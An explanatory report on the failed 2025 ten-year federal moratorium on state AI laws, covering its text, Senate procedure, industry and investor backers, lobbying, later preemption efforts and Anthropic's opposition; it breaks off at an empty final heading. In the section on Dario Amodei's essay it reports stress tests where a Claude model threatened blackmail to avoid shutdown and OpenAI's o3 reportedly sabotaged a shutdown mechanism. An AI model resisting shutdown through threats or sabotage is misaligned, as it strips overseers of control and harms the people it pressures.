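# Who backed and who opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

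## What the moratorium would have done

The moratorium on state AI laws would have stopped US states, counties and cities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. It was a provision in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the moratorium in it on 22 May 2025, and the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In the seven weeks between the provision's first publication and its removal, technology companies, investors and trade groups lobbied to keep it, while the AI company Anthropic, safety organizations, children's groups, unions and civil rights groups worked to defeat it.

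The provision relied on preemption, Congress's power under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause to override state laws. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the free-market R Street Institute, classed it as "express" preemption, meaning that Congress spells out which state laws it displaces. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that when Congress overrode state rules on aviation, product labeling or medical devices, it wrote federal rules for those fields. The moratorium was unusual because it included no federal rules for AI, and Congress had written almost none before.

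The moratorium was in a budget bill because the reconciliation procedure lets the Senate pass such a bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Byrd Rule keeps provisions with no real budget effect out of a reconciliation bill. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer then decides on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, and overturning the decision takes 60 votes. Because a ban on enforcing state laws is not obviously a budget matter, the House drafters placed it beside a $500 million appropriation for the Commerce Department to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. Supporters argued that state regulation would get in the way of spending that money well.

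### The House text and its exceptions

The House wording, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The last term was the broadest, covering any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that states could still have passed AI laws, but she doubted that many would adopt laws they could not enforce.

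The moratorium would have let states keep enforcing several kinds of law. A state could have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty, and any law whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up its licensing and procurement. It could have charged reasonable, cost-based fees that treated AI like comparable technology. It could also have applied general laws, such as fraud or discrimination statutes, to AI in the same way as to everything else. It could not have enforced a duty written only for AI, whether that duty concerned design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability.

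The text loosely joined the conditions about purpose, requirements and fees with "and", so read literally, a law had to satisfy all three to be exempt. A fraud statute would have failed because its purpose is not to speed up the adoption of AI. Most readers took the conditions as separate exemptions, as the drafters presumably intended. Haykel (2025) read them that way in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as did MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, in *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*.

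Colorado's AI Act was the law both sides focused on most. Passed in 2024, it required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and businesses using them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. MultiState listed it among the laws the moratorium would "almost certainly" have blocked. Ordinary anti-discrimination law would most likely have survived, so a job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm could still have sued under that, but nobody could have held the developer to the Act's duty of care.

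The Act never took effect. Colorado postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement, described in Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026). The new law focuses on disclosure and consumer rights when automated tools influence important decisions. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Polis, a Democrat, had also signed the original Act and was one of the few governors to favor the moratorium.

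An Illinois statute of 2024 would have fared no better than Colorado's, and Haykel rated it "likely" to be blocked. It forbids employers to use AI in employment decisions where the result discriminates against protected groups, and requires them to tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. Haykel considered it only "possible" that the moratorium would block the Texas privacy law, because just one part of that law, the right to opt out of automated profiling, looks like AI regulation. Because the moratorium made an exception for criminal penalties, on Cantwell's reading states could have kept prosecuting people who spread AI-made sexual images, but victims would have lost the right to sue that some states had given them.

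Even opponents of the moratorium disagreed about whether it would block some state laws. Cantwell listed New Hampshire's law restricting state agencies' use of AI as blocked, because agencies buy commercial systems. Haykel thought the law was safe because it did not appear to affect interstate commerce. Courts would have had to settle such disputes case by case.

### How many laws

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, counted at least 200 state laws that it would have blocked, and Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) repeated the figure. The count comes from Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium*, which the group presents as preliminary, not exhaustive, and based on the provision's broad language. The list runs from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving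 cars. It includes Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices from imitation and which Cantwell thought the moratorium would only "possibly" reach. So 200 is a fair estimate of how many laws the wording put in doubt, but no one knows how many a court would have struck down.

MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) gives a much smaller number. Of the 136 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025, only 26 placed a mandate on private companies that build or use AI. The other 110 dealt with government's own use of AI, with making and spreading deepfakes, or with matters such as school funding that bind no one. These figures don't measure the moratorium's reach, because they leave out laws enacted before 2025, including Colorado's Act, and some of the 110 would also have been at risk. They do show that companies had to comply with little of that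 year's legislation, which bears on supporters' complaint about a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws.

Supporters more often cited the roughly 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, most of which never became law. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) contrasted that number with the count in a tracker kept by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The tracker includes only bills that regulate private organizations in general. In July 2025 it listed 56 bills, of which 6 had passed.

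### From committee text to removal

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff published the provision on 11 May 2025, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. The committee approved it three days later by 29 votes to 24. Before the full House voted, the drafters added the words about interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House then passed the whole budget bill by 215 votes to 214. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, called its fate in the Senate "deeply uncertain".

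Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, took charge of the provision in the Senate. To address the Byrd Rule, he tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), the federal grants that help states build out broadband. The text of 5 June, printed in full in Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the program and barred any BEAD money from going to a state that enforced AI laws. It also let the Commerce Department take back grants already awarded and removed the exception for criminal penalties. Alvarez (2025) observed in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the ban itself still applied to every state, whether or not it took new money.

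The main dispute in June was over how much money was at stake. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, which the government had committed to the states but mostly not yet paid out. A revised text, released on 25 June, renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". Cruz maintained that it was voluntary and applied only to states that wanted a share of the new $500 million. His office told reporters that the older money was already committed, so the pause could not affect it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*.

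*The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), by the Center for American Progress, based the opposing case on the wording of the condition. The condition applied to funds for carrying out "this section", which was the statute behind the entire program. Every state would have had to certify in its routine BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause, even if it wanted none of the new money. If the department rejected a certification, it could hold back or cancel the state's whole grant. A state might give up its share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but it probably wouldn't give up its share of $42 billion.

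The parliamentarian's rulings support the critics on this point. She had cleared the provision by 22 June, so it did not need 60 votes, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025). Four days later, senators told reporters that she had reopened her review and wanted a rewrite. On 27 June she allowed the provision on the condition that it clearly apply only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). The Center for American Progress accepted that the text released that day fixed nearly all the problems the group had found.

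Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the moratorium, as worded, still operated as a prohibition that private parties could invoke in court. An AI company facing a state lawsuit could have raised it as a defense, or asked a federal judge in advance to declare the state law unenforceable. If so, a state that accepted the money would have risked its grant and also lost the power to enforce its AI laws against anyone willing to litigate.

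State officials of both parties objected throughout. Forty attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and 260 legislators from all 50 states signed letters against the provision.

At the end of June, the Cruz-Blackburn amendment offered a compromise that would have cut the moratorium's term to five years and exempted certain kinds of law, but the deal collapsed within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Senate passed the budget bill later that day by 51 to 50, the House agreed on 3 July, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

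The margin of the vote to strike the moratorium overstates the opposition to it. Cruz himself voted to strike it (Communications Daily, *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House*, 2025) but did not give up the idea. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, blamed its failure on drafting and procedure and warned that many of the 99 senators who voted to strike it did not object to overriding state AI laws in general, a view that later events support.

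### Later attempts

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed. The White House meanwhile circulated a draft executive order that would set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and would again attach conditions to broadband money. A president generally cannot override state law alone, as the legal research group LawAI explained, so such an order works through lawsuits and grant terms. In December 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The framework it promised followed in 2026 and, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), called for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would preempt state AI regulation.

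The states mostly kept regulating AI despite the president's warning. Six months later they were regulating it more, the Associated Press found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026), carried by CT Mirror. The administration kept up the pressure. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal of July 2026 singled out Colorado's AI Act, which the state had repealed two months before.

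The next serious attempt in Congress was a bipartisan discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 2 June 2026. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption, including duties for the largest developers of frontier AI, the most capable models. It would have preserved generally applicable state laws and state rules on how companies use AI products, such as companion chatbots, once they are on the market. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that it could still have displaced several state laws on developers, three of them aimed at frontier companies. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter that month opposing any preemption of state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries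 mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still a net loss as written because it would have displaced so much state law.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-oversight part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Four cosponsors from both parties joined them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill would require large developers of frontier AI to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

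## Companies, investors and trade groups in favor

### From a think tank to the House

The idea of a moratorium appears to have started with Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute. In May 2024 he proposed that Congress declare a "learning period" in which neither federal agencies nor states could place burdensome new rules on AI. More than 700 AI bills were then pending in Congress and the states, and Colorado was just adopting its AI Act. Thierer wanted Congress to rule out a general-purpose AI regulator, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and to override state and local laws that impeded a national market.

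Thierer's models for a moratorium included the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited special taxes on internet access and online commerce, and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from holding back commercial human spaceflight. Both laws covered much narrower subjects than AI, which, as Thierer wrote, touches almost every field. He therefore expected states to keep some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement. The House provision had no exceptions for whole fields like these, and it left federal agencies free to regulate.

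Thierer's *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) proposed a moratorium to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025, five weeks before committee staff published the provision. Hendrix and Lima-Strong reported that Thierer also testified for it the day before the House vote. Google and Amazon partly fund R Street, where Thierer works, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a June 2025 article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. This funding doesn't show that either company asked for the proposal.

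Some members of Congress had been considering preemption combined with a strong federal standard, an idea a bipartisan House task force floated in December 2024. Its co-chair, Jay Obernolte, told a technology conference two months later that "we can't preempt something with nothing", Obsolete reported. He then became one of the main House advocates of the moratorium, which would have preempted state laws without setting a federal standard.

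### What the companies asked the White House for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and several companies used their comments to ask for relief from state laws. OpenAI (2025) made the most detailed request. It counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would share what they knew about risks and capabilities. In return they would get a single point of contact in Washington, intelligence on threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

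OpenAI named SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. That California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would mainly have required the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophic harm. Fortune (2025) pointed out that most leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration that the government could test their models. OpenAI was therefore offering little new in exchange for preemption.

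Google asked the federal government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development" and replace it with a national framework for frontier models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) proposed a federal law to override state restrictions on developing models. *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) says the federal government should lead on regulating the market for models, while states should police harmful conduct within their borders. Meta wanted preemption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" and, in the request quoted by Obsolete, did not mention federal rules to replace them.

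The trade group TechNet made the proposal closest to the eventual provision. It called for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). TechNet's members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. Obsolete found that Amazon, in its own comment, complained of a "growing patchwork" but didn't explicitly ask for preemption, and that Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention preemption. Anthropic later opposed the moratorium in the budget bill, though it belonged to a group that had asked for a limited one.

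Most of the companies that asked for preemption also wanted some federal framework, which the moratorium didn't provide. How much that mattered varied by company. OpenAI's framework was voluntary, so a company could have declined to join and faced no new federal duties, though it would also have gone without the protection from state law. TechNet's pause would have ended once national standards arrived, whereas the moratorium would have lasted ten years with or without them.

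The moratorium also covered far more kinds of law than most of these requests did. OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and TechNet wrote about frontier models or model development, but the House text extended to software that screens tenants or job applicants. It would even have limited the role that Andreessen Horowitz had reserved for states, because a state that found a gap in its fraud or discrimination law could not have filled it with a rule written for AI.

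### Who lobbied for the provision, and how openly

Once the provision was in the bill, the largest companies "largely deferred" to trade associations, such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the technology group INCOMPAS, to argue for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). The Chamber publicly supported the provision because it would stop "confusing" state and local AI rules. The Financial Times reported that a lobbyist acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was also pushing for it. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz and TechNet did not reply to Obsolete's requests for comment.

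Meta has also given tens of millions of dollars to American Edge, an advocacy group that supported the moratorium. American Edge told Punchbowl News that it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and digital advertising for the campaign. Its recent ads showed American manufacturers who use AI, one of whom warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

Individual investors and founders supported the moratorium more directly. On 25 June 2025, when the provision was in trouble among Senate Republicans, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz shared posts in favor of it. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, urged Republicans on X to keep it and called it "absolutely critical" for the country's future. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined the campaign the same day.

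Microsoft and OpenAI spoke publicly about the differing state laws that the moratorium was meant to prevent. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", a stronger position than the company had taken in its Action Plan comment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, supported preemption in a LinkedIn post. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a live podcast recording that a patchwork "would probably be a real mess", although he still thought some regulation was necessary. Humphries's and Altman's objections to differing state laws did not amount to an endorsement of a ten-year ban with no federal rules.

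Neil Chilson was among the moratorium's loudest advocates. He is head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. The institute doesn't disclose its donors, but Chilson told Politico that they included "Silicon Valley and Austin types". The institute also published a reply to Republican governors who doubted the moratorium. Obsolete criticized the reply for not mentioning the risk to states' existing broadband grants.

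What happened in private is much less certain. One unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, not from the big technology companies. The lobbyist said that the big companies also wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it would look greedy, and that the investors, who had less experience in Washington, asked for everything they wanted. The claim that Andreessen Horowitz was the main source comes only from this lobbyist, whom the article describes as an opponent of the moratorium.

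Another anonymous source, a political consultant who advised groups fighting the moratorium, gave a somewhat different history. The consultant said the moratorium began as a coordinated effort by technology companies that already faced AI bills in several states and hoped to make other legislatures hesitate. But the consultant agreed that Andreessen Horowitz and Meta were the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety laws.

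One critic, Jason Van Beek, said under his own name that Andreessen Horowitz and other technology lobbyists were "certainly pushing" preemption. Van Beek is a former Senate aide who now lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization. Bloomberg Government called the ban a top priority for Meta and for venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz's support is well documented, but it isn't clear whether the firm originated the provision.

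### The supporters' case

Supporters worried most about small companies. Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that a large company can hire lawyers to follow the law in every state, whereas some startups have no lawyer at all. They argued that complicated reporting rules therefore favor the biggest companies over their smaller competitors. Thierer wrote in his original proposal that developers of open-source AI were also at risk. Governor Polis had similar doubts about Colorado's Act even as he signed it, fearing a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI".

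This argument is stronger against some state laws than others. Colorado's original Act applied even to businesses that only used high-risk systems, so a small employer with a hiring tool might well have needed legal advice. SB 1047 was aimed mainly at the largest developers and posed little direct risk to a startup without a lawyer. A moratorium limited to laws that burden small firms would have addressed the complaint, but the House version protected the largest companies as fully as the small ones.

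Supporters also argued that AI is a national market. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, and it can't easily build a separate version for each state. Andreessen Horowitz argued that if even a few states set different rules for models, companies might struggle to offer their products across state lines and development might slow. The firm preferred to regulate what people do with AI instead of how developers build it. It compared this to the law on computers, where using a computer to harm someone is illegal but nobody legislates how to build one.

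On this view, the exception for general laws would have kept the public protected, and Thierer noted in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that states could even have passed new general laws. The argument is weaker for harms that general laws handle badly. A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination only if she has reason to suspect it, and without a notice rule like the one in Illinois, she may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

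OpenAI put more weight on competition with China. It argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so strict state rules would hold back only the American companies. It also feared that some laws would reduce the data available for training American models. Andreessen Horowitz warned that if American developers fell behind, users would turn to foreign products.

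Obsolete replied that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States. For instance, Chinese companies turned off image recognition in their chatbots during the national college entrance exams in June 2025. Such restrictions had not stopped China from narrowing the American lead, reportedly from years to months. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation in itself loses the race. It doesn't fully answer OpenAI's point about unequal enforcement, but that point matters only if the laws burden American developers substantially, and OpenAI's example was a bill that never became law.

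Finally, Thierer thought a pause would let legislators see which predicted harms occurred before they wrote rules against them. Altman similarly argued that AI was changing so fast that a rule that took years to write could be outdated by the time it took effect. He hoped for an adaptive approach aimed narrowly at dangerous capabilities.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, answered this argument in 2024. He said companies had given similar warnings about a patchwork when California passed its data privacy law in 2018, and six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. He also accused some companies of telling states to wait for Congress while making it impossible for Congress to act. The same objection applied to the moratorium, because it put no pressure on Congress to write federal rules within the ten years, and companies that preferred no rules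 at all would have had good reason to let that time pass.

### Whether state laws conflict

Supporters often described state AI laws as "conflicting." In the strict sense, two laws conflict when a company can't obey both. Obsolete's author publicly asked the moratorium's supporters for an example of this among state AI laws. Chilson replied that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI. The author objected that laws can be inconsistent without contradicting each other, and Chilson offered no example of two laws that a company couldn't both obey.

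The article itself examined a more promising candidate. Colorado's original AI Act required companies to keep hiring data so they could prove they had not discriminated, while California's privacy law lets people demand that companies delete their data. Despite the apparent conflict, a company that hired in both states could comply with both laws, because California's allows a company to keep data that another law requires it to keep.

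The supporters' better argument was that differences between state laws are costly even when the laws don't conflict. Fifty-seven definitions don't contradict each other, but companies have to work out which ones cover their products. ICLE (2025), a law and economics research center that discloses corporate funding, argued that such legal costs are largely fixed and so fall hardest on small firms. A company with ten employees needs much the same legal advice as one with ten thousand, but has far less revenue to pay for it.

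This cost was real in 2025 and could grow, but it was much smaller than the number of pending bills suggested. Thierer was counting pending bills when he warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks", and MultiState's count of the mandates states enacted that year was far smaller.

Thierer made a somewhat different complaint in his later testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. California had almost 50 AI bills pending and New York more than 130, and he argued that companies across the country would follow whichever large state was strictest. Obsolete agreed that companies typically do this. If so, a company faces something closer to one demanding standard than to fifty incompatible ones. The objection is then that California and New York would be setting rules for everyone else, which is a serious concern in a federal system but has more to do with political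 power than with the cost of compliance.

A commentary in Tech Policy Press accepted the case for a moratorium, but only a much narrower one than Republicans had proposed. That conclusion fits the evidence fairly well. The burden on small firms and the difficulty of building models to several specifications could justify preempting some state rules on developers, but neither is a reason to block state laws on deepfakes or AI in hiring.

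### After the defeat

The companies resumed lobbying within weeks. By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Meanwhile, five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI laws.

Some supporters also made fuller proposals. In December 2025, a week after Trump signed his order against state AI laws, Andreessen Horowitz offered Congress ideas for federal legislation that would leave states some powers, The Daily Upside reported. These ideas were closer to the firm's March 2025 comment than to the moratorium. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* later suggested a federal "frontier AI regulatory organization", modeled on existing professional and industry regulators. The paper described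 new federal regimes that duplicated existing law on everyday applications as unnecessary.

The industry put money into elections through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The network campaigns for a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. An affiliated group, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

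Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White. In early December 2026, the tracker showed $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent on congressional races. The $80.8 million may count $5 million twice, because NOTUS reported that most of the money Think Big received in 2025 came from Leading the Future. By April 2026, the network had announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, might explain the difference.

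The network spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember running in a Democratic primary for the House, and almost nothing against anyone else. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of powerful AI models. He lost in June 2026. The spending may have discouraged other legislators from writing similar laws, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

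In the general election, the network spent about $10 million, mostly on seats that its candidates were likely to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) linked this caution to public anger over data centers and the threat to jobs. Among candidates in competitive races, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent about $5 million on her, and she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

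Democrats won control of Congress that night. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank, Stan reported, enough to remain influential in the next fight over preemption. But Altman, whose company's president had helped fund the network, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

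## Anthropic and the AI safety organizations against it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, broke with most of the AI industry by campaigning against the moratorium. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company to focus more narrowly on AI safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the moratorium in a New York Times guest essay on 5 June 2025, the day the Senate version appeared. He objected to overriding state laws without a federal rule to replace them, but he was willing to see them give way to a national standard.

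### Amodei's essay

The essay opened with a stress test in which Anthropic's newest Claude model threatened to send a man's wife evidence of his affair unless he dropped his plan to shut it down, according to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. Amodei then gave examples from two competitors. OpenAI's o3 model had reportedly written code to prevent its own shutdown, and a Google Gemini model was getting close to being able to help people carry out cyberattacks. Palisade Research, an outside firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, made the o3 finding. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though Palisade had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

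Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Reason that the blackmail test was "very contrived" because people can turn an AI system off. That is a good reason not to treat the test as a forecast. But Amodei's argument relied only on the weaker claim that models sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend, and that the public hears about it only if the developers choose to publish.

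Amodei compared such tests to wind-tunnel trials, which expose an aircraft's defects before it carries passengers, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He acknowledged that AI was already raising productivity in areas such as medical triage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their policies for managing risk and gave independent researchers access to their models, but no federal law required them to.

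Amodei wrote that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025) quotes his belief that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He argued that without a plan for a federal response, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy as a backstop.

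Altman and other supporters of the moratorium also cited the speed of AI progress, arguing that AI was moving too fast for legislators to write good rules. A ten-year ban, however, is also a rule that Congress would have had to get right in advance. If nobody can foresee AI in 2035, that is a reason to keep any law easy to revise. But Congress would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate to lift the ban early.

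Amodei shared some of the supporters' aims. He wanted to counter China through export controls on advanced chips and the military's use of trusted AI systems. Anthropic also said in July 2025 that it shared the Trump administration's concern about an "inconsistent and burdensome patchwork of laws". It preferred a single national standard but still opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act.

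The essay was an appeal to Congress and the White House for a transparency standard. The standard would require developers of the most capable models to post on their websites how they test the models, limit the risks and decide on a release. Under the proposal, states could adopt narrow disclosure rules until Congress acted, and the federal law would then override them.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave the details on 7 July, six days after the Senate vote. Each covered company would write a "secure development framework", a plan for assessing and reducing the risk that its models help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, or cause harm by acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. The company would publish the plan, certify that it was complying, and release a summary of its tests with each new model. Lying about compliance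 would be illegal, partly so that existing whistleblower laws could protect an employee who reported the lie.

To spare small companies, Anthropic suggested covering only developers whose annual revenue reached around $100 million or whose research or capital spending reached around $1 billion a year. Under the proposal, these companies would have written their own safety plans, and the government could have punished them for lying about a plan but not for having a weak one.

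### Lobbying and the White House's anger

Anthropic was already lobbying when the essay appeared. In *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, Albergotti (2025) reported on 30 May, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the company had been urging members of Congress to vote against the bill. Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei later said the company objected only to the budget bill's moratorium.

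The lobbying angered White House staff who worked on AI policy. At one meeting, officials complained that Anthropic had hired several people from the Biden administration, although it also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. They also objected that Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official who advised Anthropic, opposed the administration's deal to let Gulf states import advanced AI chips, and that Amodei had predicted AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

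Albergotti doubted that the lobbying would make much difference, because the moratorium already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts. The lobbying's effect is hard to judge. The Cruz-Blackburn amendment collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned it, reportedly after hearing from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others, according to Center for AI Safety's *Senate Removes State AI Regulation Moratorium*. This suggests that pressure from the populist right mattered more than lobbying by an AI company.

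### The charge of regulatory capture

In June 2025, the libertarian magazine Reason made a version of the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. It argued that an established company gains when the law hinders its rivals, and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got what he wanted.

The critics Reason quoted accepted more of Amodei's position than the headline suggests. Mittelsteadt called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go", but thought fifty state versions would be burdensome and could even make models harder to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency to include audits, liability and sometimes criminal penalties. They disagreed with Amodei mainly about whether states should be free to act until Congress did.

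The charge became more prominent in October 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a short essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Axios' *New AI battle* reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of stoking fear as part of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Within days he added that the company was deliberately presenting itself as a foe of the administration, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. The investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

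Amodei (2025) answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He saw a greater danger in selling American chips to China than in a state law that applied only to the largest companies.

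The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden startups. SB 53 applied to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year, and spared nearly all of its smaller competitors. The law could still have favored Anthropic over large rivals that had published less, because it largely required what Anthropic was already doing and they would have had more to change. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had similar policies, which suggests that Anthropic gained no great advantage over its main competitors.

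Anthropic also had a commercial reason to talk about safety. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe had made its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers value. It called a later essay by Amodei partly a "marketing message" but did not accuse him of insincerity. Sacks was open to a similar suspicion. Axios pointed out that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley tech circles.

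### What the safety organizations feared losing

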